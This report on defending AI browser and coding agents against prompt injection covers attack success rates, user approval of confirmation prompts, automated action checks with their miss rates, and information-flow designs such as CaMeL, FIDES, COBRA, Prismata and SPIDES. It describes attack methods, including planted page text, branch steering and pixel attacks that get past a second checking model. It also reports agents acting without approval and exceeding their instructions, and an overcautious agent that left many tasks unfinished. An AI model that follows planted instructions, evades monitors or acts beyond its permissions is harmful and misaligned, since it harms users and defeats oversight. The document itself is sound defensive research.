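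Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the newest model tested, was both the strongest attacker and the strongest defender. When it defended, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% by the end. Attacks on the six other models, which included older Gemini models and several with downloadable weights, succeeded in 90% to 99% of scenarios by the end.

The strength of the attacker mattered as much as the number of attempts. Weaker attacking models, including three with downloadable weights, succeeded in at most about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Google also ran Argon as an attacker without its usual safety filters, which an ordinary customer presumably couldn't do, so few outsiders are likely to have an attacker this strong currently. That may change as freely available models improve, so defences that work well now will need to be retested.

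These results probably overstate the risk of serious harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows stray instructions at all, not whether it recognises danger. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money. But an attacker can sometimes combine harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result. The researchers also switched off Gemini's external defences for the main test, and none of the scenarios involved browsing real websites.

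### How many tries a real attacker gets

One objection is that real attackers rarely get 64 or 320 tries with feedback against a known target. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know which agent will read it or what the user will have asked for, and may never find out whether it worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call the conditions of their competition "more permissive than typical real-world conditions". Contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they also had to hide the attack from the user, which made success harder. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of them, depending on the model.

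The objection is convincing for most of the injections researchers have found on the open web, because their writers mostly copy a few templates and leave them in place for months. For those pages, the 0.49% to 4.00% in the first column of the table above is probably a better guide than the figures after revision.

It is much less convincing when the attacker targets a popular product. Anyone can open an account, test the agent on a private page of their own, and revise the page until it works before publishing it. GPT-Red did something similar with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. However, it had a description of the system and a close copy of it, which an outsider might lack.

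An attacker may need only a few tries. Eight were enough to succeed on most tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with or without the filter. Kurakin and colleagues also used a model that anyone can download to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash while Google's outside defences were switched on. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, within 25 attempts each. That rate is low, but the attack didn't need secret access or a large budget.

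Practice on earlier tasks can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when it started each one from scratch, and in 95% when it could keep notes on what had worked in earlier scenarios.

Attacks carry over less reliably from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues reused successful pop-ups, unchanged, against two other small models, and 84% to 95% worked. But Wallace and colleagues found that attacks tailored to one of nine models often failed against the others, and Kurakin and colleagues note that less than 1% of attacks reused from the public competition work against recent Gemini models. An attacker would do best to practise on the exact product, and may have to start again if the developer updates the model.

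Developers can also hide a model's reasoning so that attackers have less to learn from. A weaker attacking model succeeded in 8% of scenarios within 150 attempts when it could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, and in none when it couldn't. Most products don't show users this reasoning in full, so tests that reveal it are somewhat harsher than real conditions.

A successful attack may also go unnoticed for a while, because the agent can still finish the user's task. When Chen and colleagues tested the agent with the filter, the agent finished the task in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed something.

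## Confirmation prompts and approval of actions

If an agent's model follows a planted instruction, the user may still be able to stop the damage. Most products ask for approval before making a purchase or sending a message. In experiments, however, people approved many harmful actions, including some that were obviously dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most requests for approval in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automated check that runs by default.

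### When products ask

OpenAI's earlier web agents, ChatGPT agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, asked the user to confirm actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The OpenAI help page *ChatGPT agent* also describes a watch mode, which required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. On a bank's site, for example, the Atlas agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

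Atlas also had a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* explains that in this mode the agent ignored the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. A hijacked agent could still give a false answer, but it couldn't open an email account the user had left signed in. OpenAI advised people to use this mode for any task that didn't need their accounts. It also warned against broad requests, such as asking the agent to deal with all their email, because hidden instructions can more easily influence an agent with a lot of freedom.

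Neither product is still available. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* gives August 9, 2026 as the date when Atlas would stop working, and the software vendor Spur reports that OpenAI has also switched off ChatGPT's agent mode. ChatGPT Work replaces both, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as an agent whose users can "approve important actions as it works".

ChatGPT Work can use a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser couldn't sign in or pay, and a task that required either stopped. Notebookcheck reports that since August 25 the browser has paused at login pages and shown a form where the user types the password, which OpenAI says the model never sees. The session stays signed in afterwards, so one decision to grant access may cover many later actions.

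Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the company's Chrome agent, auto browse, aims to get confirmation before it starts a task, sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data, schedules an event or opens a site with very sensitive financial or health data. The agent needs permission to sign in with a saved password. It may also hand control back to the user to make the final payment, accept the terms of service or create an account.

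Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains what triggers some of Chrome's confirmation prompts. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites. The agent "will try to pause" before making purchases or sending messages, and Google is still working on the cases it misses. Chrome doesn't prompt the user about every new site, because a separate model determines whether the site is relevant to the task.

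If a fixed list determines which actions need confirmation, the agent prompts the user whatever the page contains. If the agent's model decides when to ask, an injection that misleads the model may also stop it from asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions or to approve or deny actions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so. On its help page, OpenAI promised confirmations for high-impact actions. The help page and the researchers' findings could both be accurate if the model chose when to ask.

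Michael and Roesner found a similar problem in Claude's chat product. Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't require Claude to ask first. Anthropic has since moved further from case-by-case approval, announcing on October 22 that an automated check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

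### One purchase, three outcomes

Suppose the resident from the earlier example asks an agent to compare three garden shops and buy the cheapest compost bin. Shop A charges £30, shop B £45 and shop C £50. Shop B has hidden an instruction in its page.

In one version, the instruction makes the agent add a £60 insurance plan to the basket. The confirmation prompt lists both items and a total of £105. The resident, who expected to pay about £30, notices the insurance and refuses. The prompt works here because the action itself is harmful and the resident can see that from the prompt.

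In another version, the hidden text makes the agent treat shop A as sold out. The agent reports that the cheapest available bin costs £45 and prompts the resident to approve buying it from shop B. The prompt shows the correct item, price and shop, so the resident approves and pays £15 too much. If the resident had asked only for a comparison, there would have been no prompt, because there would have been no action to confirm. Confirmations therefore do little against corrupted answers. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attackers corrupted answers more often than they caused unwanted changes.

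The confirmation prompt can also be wrong. Suppose the hidden text leads the agent to choose a monthly subscription and mistake it for a single purchase. If the agent writes the prompt, it will ask the user to approve "one compost bin, £45". Software that copied the details from the checkout form would show the subscription, provided the form is accurate.

A confirmation prompt may describe an action accurately and still omit what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file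 to notice the problem.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic put the share at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

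Researchers saw the same habits long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people accepted consent boxes resembling familiar ones without much thought. The studies also found that the effect of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

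Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

To test how well people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

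Fatigue made the testers worse, but more than four in five missed the command even early on, so asking fewer questions would not have fixed the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that it would replace these prompts. Even so, the catch rate is so low that ordinary users could catch several times as many attacks and still miss many.

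### What a better prompt can do

More information in the confirmation prompt helps. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, with 20 people using each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
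| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design would show the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The design relies on a recorder outside the agent, so the user doesn't have to rely on a misled agent's account of its own behaviour.

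Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Neither design did better than the other when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

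Even with the best design, volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as they did with the short description. Real users would probably do worse, because they see harmful requests far less often than the volunteers did and have less reason to look for them.

### What people miss on a page

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied whether people notice malicious instructions in fine print. They asked 39 people to complete web tasks as a fictional person and told them to avoid privacy violations. In one task, a privacy policy popped up with malicious instructions buried in it. Thirty-eight of the 39 accepted it, and about 35 then entered sensitive information that the task didn't call for.

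The participants did the tasks themselves, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people supervise an agent. Still, people who skip the fine print when doing a task themselves seem unlikely to read it when an agent is doing the task for them.

The study also shows a drawback of cautious agents. Operator, an early OpenAI web agent, obeyed the fine print in 18% of cases, compared with 74% for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Operator stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it encountered potentially sensitive information, even when the task required it. It finished only 26% to 51% of its tasks, depending on the type of attack.

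*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision more directly. Each of its 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could object by pausing or skipping a recording. Every site contained one manipulative design.

When a site had selected unwanted options in advance, people avoided them 80.0% of the time while supervising the Operator agent and 33.3% of the time when working alone. When a site disguised important information, the figures were 33.3% and 20.0%. Only about 11 people tried each design in each condition, so these figures are rough.

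In separate tests without participants, Operator had stopped to ask the user on both of those sites. A pause therefore seems to help people catch a problem they can see, such as a ticked box, but helps much less when the page hides the problem from them too. Participants also tended to focus on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

People may not be watching for attacks at all. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, perhaps because the warnings made it seem open about its risks. The warnings that worked best interrupted people's work and were easy to check.

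### An automated reviewer

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, has two parts. The first is a content filter for web pages, files and other outside material. When the filter flags something, the software warns the agent's model to treat that material with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

The second part, an action check, is a classifier built on a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. This makes it hard for an attacker to address the classifier directly and prevents a misled agent from arguing that its action is safe.

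Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't need to see the file to recognise that the user never asked for this. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed.

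Chrome has a similar check, the User Alignment Critic. Parker describes it as a separate model that receives only a summary of each proposed action and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Parker gives no error rates.

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with more careful reasoning. The table shows how this second step changes the error rates.

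| Test | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 harmless actions, the second look reduces unnecessary blocks from more than 40 to about two, but it also makes the classifier miss about three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

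In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Automated checks can be done without a language model. Hossain and colleagues also let their recorder block actions that broke the user's original instructions, without asking anyone for approval. For one small agent, attacked runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

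### Whether the classifier is better than the user

The main argument for auto mode is that it does better than people who click through prompts. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

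Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people think harder about the few questions that remain, which is another benefit supporters hope for. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

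One group of participants decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the seven that went too far. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for participants to decide. This group answered far fewer questions but approved 46.1% of the seven.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 66.8% of them.

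The simulation was short, so fatigue had little time to build up. Asking fewer questions might help more over a full working day. Users might also welcome some of the extra actions. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

The objection to auto mode is that it adds another fallible classifier that attackers can try to evade. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's project, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also did well in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, which used planted instructions.

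A harsher test used deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 scenarios about managing software systems. Many of the misses were edits to files inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier because, according to Anthropic, users can review and undo them later. The result is weak evidence about ordinary requests, but it suggests that auto mode is a poor substitute for a user who gives clear instructions.

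Google calls monitoring the most important protection for someone using auto browse, while Anthropic recommends personal review mainly for high-stakes work, such as changes to systems that a business depends on. Anthropic's advice fits the evidence on attention better, since few people can watch closely all day. But Anthropic's error rates come from programming, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous, whereas a harmful purchase on the web may look like any other.

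Auto mode would probably not save the resident from overpaying for the compost bin. The classifier would receive a request for the cheapest bin and an order for a £45 bin, but not the page where shop A sells one for £30. A spending limit of £40 would stop the order even if the agent, the classifier and the resident had all been fooled.

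## Limits on what the agent can see and do

A £40 spending limit works however persuasive a page is, because ordinary software enforces it without reading the page. Researchers have built agents that apply the same idea much more widely. The rules in these systems limit which text can influence the agent and what the agent can do afterwards, rather than trying to recognise attacks. In their developers' tests, few or no attacks got past the rules, but the agents usually completed fewer tasks, and attackers could still cause any harm that the rules allowed.

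### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison suggested the basic design, which splits the agent between two language models. A planning model chooses actions without ever reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't act. The software stores outside text and the quarantined model's output in variables, which are named containers that the planning model can pass along without reading their contents.

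*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent as a Slack message. The planning model fetches the emails, which go straight into a variable. It asks the quarantined model for a summary, which goes into a second variable, and then sends that variable to the right person. If one email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the order reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. The email could still make the summary false or empty.

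CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns the plan into a program. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planning model writes the whole program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model when the program needs a value from a document or message.

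This guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan, a property known as control-flow integrity, but the values passing through the plan can still be false. If the program pays the account number listed on an invoice and that number is false, the money will go to the wrong account unless another rule stops the payment. CaMeL can apply such rules because it also records where each value came from and who may read it.

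### Labels on data

Information-flow control makes these rules systematic by giving every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The other lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read text based on both.

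Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that checks these labels before it acts. It has two basic rules, which a developer can combine or adjust for each tool:

- an action with real consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it;
- data can go only to recipients who may read it.

The first rule would prevent an ordinary agent from making payments for the rest of a session once it had read a single outside email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables, hidden from the planning model. The planning model can query the quarantined model about that text and restrict the answer to yes or no. A developer may choose to let the agent act on the answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, although an attacker could still change a no to a yes.

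The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using the older GPT-4o model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows how many fewer harmless tasks the agent completed with this protection.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
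| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the lost tasks fail because GPT-4o handles variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks fail by design, including several banking tasks that require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

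FIDES stops an agent from copying private data to an unauthorised place, but the agent's choice of action can still reveal something about that data. For example, if an agent opens one page when a bank balance is high and another when it is low, anyone who can observe its visits learns something about the balance.

### Why the web is harder

FIDES and CaMeL were designed for tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends a given message to a given person. A web agent mostly clicks, and what a click does depends on the page. Villa, Tan and colleagues argue that CaMeL therefore can't be moved to the web without changes. The planning model needs to know the page to write the steps in advance, but looking at the page means reading whatever strangers have put there.

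Foerster and colleagues tried planning ahead anyway, with agents that work from screenshots. Their planning model writes a program with a branch for each possibility it predicts, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without this protection. With it, the agent completed 31 of them at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, and a version that planned one step at a time, as FIDES does, used 29.6 times as many.

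Attackers can also exploit the branches. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, an advert that imitates one can get the agent to click on it without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the branching version of CaMeL, and in 67 against an ordinary agent.

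Before the agent reads anything, the researchers' own system, COBRA, limits which sites it may contact on each branch and, where possible, which requests it may send and what values they may contain. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark and kept 97% of the branching agent's performance on harmless tasks. However, the researchers designed those attacks around the protections they had built. Planning without seeing the screen also still reduces performance. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% inside COBRA.

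### Limits by site

Deployed browsers use simpler limits. Google's published design for Chrome's agent keeps two lists of sites for each task. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but can read, click and type on sites on the second. Anything it reads can be sent only to sites on the second list. The model that selects which sites are relevant to the task doesn't receive page content. Adverts and other embedded frames from unlisted sites never reach the agent.

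Opening a page can leak data too, because a web address can contain private details. Chrome therefore lets the agent's model write only addresses that are already known and public. Parker noted in December 2025 that the first version kept only the list of sites the agent could both read and act on. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same approach and adds that, in Chrome's business version, an employee's agent can't open or export data that the employee isn't allowed to. Neither source reports how many attacks these limits stop.

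Per-site permissions like Chrome's matter because agents weaken the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An agent can read a bank statement on one site, keep it in its history, and later type it into a form on another site. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the five agentic browsers they tested sometimes carried data between sites in this way, even without an attack.

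SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. Before the agent writes that data to a different site, SOPGuard asks the user for permission. It prevented every unauthorised transfer in its developers' benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

Limiting which sites an agent can reach doesn't prevent harm within a site it is allowed to use. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA against 19 attacks from WASP, a published set of attacks on web agents. With limits on sites alone, COBRA blocked all five attacks that tried to reach another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. In one of those 14, a user asked the agent to comment on a bug report on GitLab, a site for programmers, and the attack tried to add an access key to one of the user's projects there.

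COBRA blocked all 19 once it had a site map, a list that translates the messages a browser sends into actions such as "post a comment". The idea comes from *ceLLMate* (2025), which relies on web developers to supply the maps. Few developers may do so, and some may prefer human visitors, who look at adverts, to agents. Zingrillo and colleagues also generated maps automatically by crawling sites, and these covered every action needed for 18 of 25 tasks.

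### Prismata and permissions for parts of a page

Prismata, a system by Villa and colleagues, sets permissions within a page without help from the site's owner. HTML nests elements, so the reply button under a review sits inside that review, which sits inside a section with a heading such as "Reviews". Prismata uses this nesting for two checks before the agent receives the page.

The first check covers everything the agent could click or fill in. For each button, a language model receives only the user's request, the button's text and the elements that enclose it, and judges whether the task needs the button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page therefore can't affect the verdict on an account settings button.

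The second check looks for text written by strangers. A model labels each element on the page before reading what is inside it, starting with the outermost. Once a heading marks a section as reviews, everything in that section gets the same label, and no element can have more privileges than the one that contains it. Ordinary software then removes strangers' text that the task doesn't need, makes the rest read-only, and blocks any click the permissions don't allow. When the two checks disagree, the stricter one applies.

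To corrupt both checks, an attacker's text has to enclose the button, with no heading or other clue before it. Villa and colleagues looked for such places on 5,664 pages. Of 90,408 pieces of strangers' content, 1,086 had something clickable inside, and 94 of those had no earlier clue. The paper puts the remaining risk at about 0.1% by dividing the 94 by all 90,408 pieces, most of which had nothing to click. Among the 1,086 that did, the share was 8.7%. In most of the 94, the clickable item was an ordinary link, which should do little harm on a well-built site.

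The threat model assumes an honest site where strangers can post text or place adverts. The attacker may guess the user's task and revise the attack. Villa and colleagues exclude altered images and any attack that needs no extra permissions, such as a fake review that promotes a product.

Prismata was tested on practice websites with three kinds of malicious pop-up and an agent that used GPT-5.4 mini. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

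| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Model cost for a set of 20 tasks | $1.11 | $1.62 |

In a smaller test with adapted pop-ups, attack success rates fell to zero from between 65% and 100%. Pop-ups are probably an easy case for Prismata, because hardly any task requires them and the software can delete them. An injection inside a review that the agent has to read would be a harder test.

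The dollar figures also depend on reusing labels from similar pages, which greatly reduced the cost. Even with this reuse, total request time for the 20 tasks rose from about 1,650 to about 4,130 seconds, though some requests can run at the same time.

### SPIDES and labels from websites

Another approach is to have websites label their own content. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) substitute a placeholder for everything a site marks as untrusted. If the agent needs something from the hidden text, a quarantined model reads it and can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or an option from a list. None of the attacks they adapted from WASP succeeded, and costs rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84. Labelling may take little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

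*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to full information-flow control. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, assumed to be the only ones where they have accounts. Those sites mark which parts of a page were written by strangers and which other sites may read the private parts. Everything on sites not on the list counts as untrusted and public.

SPIDES hides untrusted and private text in variables. The agent can open a variable, but its later actions then carry that variable's labels. On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, SPIDES allows a click or a submission only if nothing untrusted influenced it. It allows typing without submitting, or acting on an untrusted site, if the receiving site is permitted to read the data. SPIDES asks the user to approve any action that breaks these rules, and never lets the agent run its own code on a page.

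The threat model is unusually harsh because the researchers replaced the main model's next actions with the attacker's whenever a planted instruction reached that model. The results measure how well the rules contain an already compromised model. The test used 28 practice websites with accurate labels, 56 harmless tasks and 56 attack scenarios. The table gives the range across five models, which is partly calculated from the published breakdowns.

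| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack scenarios that succeeded | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–91% | 58–96% | – |
| SOPGuard | 58–93% | 53–73% | 0.22 |
| Content masking | 43–68% | 5–7% | – |
| SPIDES | 67–86% | 0% | 1.84 |

SPIDES cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as an undefended agent, and usually completed somewhat fewer tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, the completion rate fell from about 88% to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, it rose from 58% to 67%, because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages that would otherwise have triggered the provider's safety filters.

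The zero in the table comes from a test in which a simulated user turned down every request that an attacker had influenced and approved every harmless one. In the experiments on confirmation prompts, real people approved many harmful requests, so some of these attacks would probably succeed in practice. The rules also depend on labels that real websites don't yet supply.

### A shop's reviews and basket

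Suppose the resident asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed compost bin from one shop. The agent may read the shop's reviews and the resident's basket, but may send data only to the shop. Product names and prices are trusted and public. Reviews are also public, but untrusted. The basket and delivery address are trusted, but only the resident and the shop may read them.

One review contains a planted instruction. If the agent reads both the review and the basket, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and only the resident and the shop may read it. The table shows what the shop-only rule would stop, and what else a stricter rule would stop by also blocking any click, submission or page visit that untrusted text has influenced.

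| What the agent tries to do | Data only to the shop | Stricter rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Send the delivery address to another site | Blocked | Blocked |
| Open another site through a link that contains the delivery address | Blocked, if the rule covers web addresses | Blocked |
| Publish the delivery address as a review in the shop | Allowed | Blocked |
| Buy a worse bin because of a fake review | Allowed | Blocked, along with every other purchase based on reviews |

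One attack in the SPIDES test closely resembles the third row. A message on a practice social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard did not intervene, and the attack worked in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but blocked the click that would have saved it.

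The problem in the last row is harder to fix because the resident asked the agent to rely on reviews. The quarantined model could read the reviews and name one of three bins. That answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, which is too little to leak an address but enough to determine who gets the money. Content masking allows answers of this kind. In the SPIDES test, 43% to 63% of attacks that planted false data got past it, although the test included only six such scenarios.

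### False answers, wrong rules and screenshots

If the resident only wants to know which bin is best, there may be no action for a rule to block. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless, so by default FIDES doesn't check it. A system could warn the resident that an answer came from untrusted text, but the same warning would apply to nearly everything an agent learns from reviews. Free text that the agent posts is a similar problem. Two further WASP attacks depended on the wording of a comment that the agent was allowed to write, and COBRA can't judge wording.

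These safeguards also depend on correct rules and labels. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's automatically generated limits with their own handwritten limits for 30 cases. The generated limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. Villa and colleagues compared Prismata's labels with an expert's on 20 pages. With the most cautious labelling model, the expert agreed with 98.7% of what Prismata let through, but one wrongly permitted button can be enough for an attack. SPIDES trusts the labels from every site on the user's list, so a dishonest site on that list could mark an attacker's text as trusted.

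Agents that rely on screenshots are harder to protect. Prismata and SPIDES work on the text and structure of a page, and a screenshot has neither. Content masking can still help by covering untrusted regions before the browser draws the page. Without it, an attacker can alter the pixels of an advert so that the model reading the screen reports the wrong place to click. Foerster and colleagues found that such an attack got past a second model they had added to check the first.

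COBRA may be unable to verify a value on the screen, even when the screenshot is genuine. Some shops' checkout requests contain only item numbers, so COBRA would have to read the total from the screen, where an advert could display a false one. An agent that controls a whole computer can also send email or change files without making any web request for COBRA to check.

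## Tests of complete products

A complete product combines a trained model with content filters, action checks and permissions, so attacks may succeed on it far less often than on the model alone. Anthropic publishes test figures for its products in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, no attack succeeded in the browser test with auto mode on. Outside researchers have still made released AI browsers reveal login details, and one researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts.

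### Anthropic's first browser chart

Anthropic's November 2025 figures came from tests of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the company's models use a person's browser. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work. Without the extension's safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first preview reduced this only to 7.6%, while a new set reduced it to 1.4%.

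The three other models in the chart were easier to fool when they worked alone, with rates of 12.0% to 13.8%. The new safeguards lowered those rates to between 1.9% and 2.4%. The weakest model with the new safeguards did much better than the strongest model without them.

Anthropic cited these improvements when it opened the extension to more customers, so it had a commercial interest in the results. It also called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk". In the same post, it said that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, which suggests that skilled people would have succeeded more often than the attacker in the chart.

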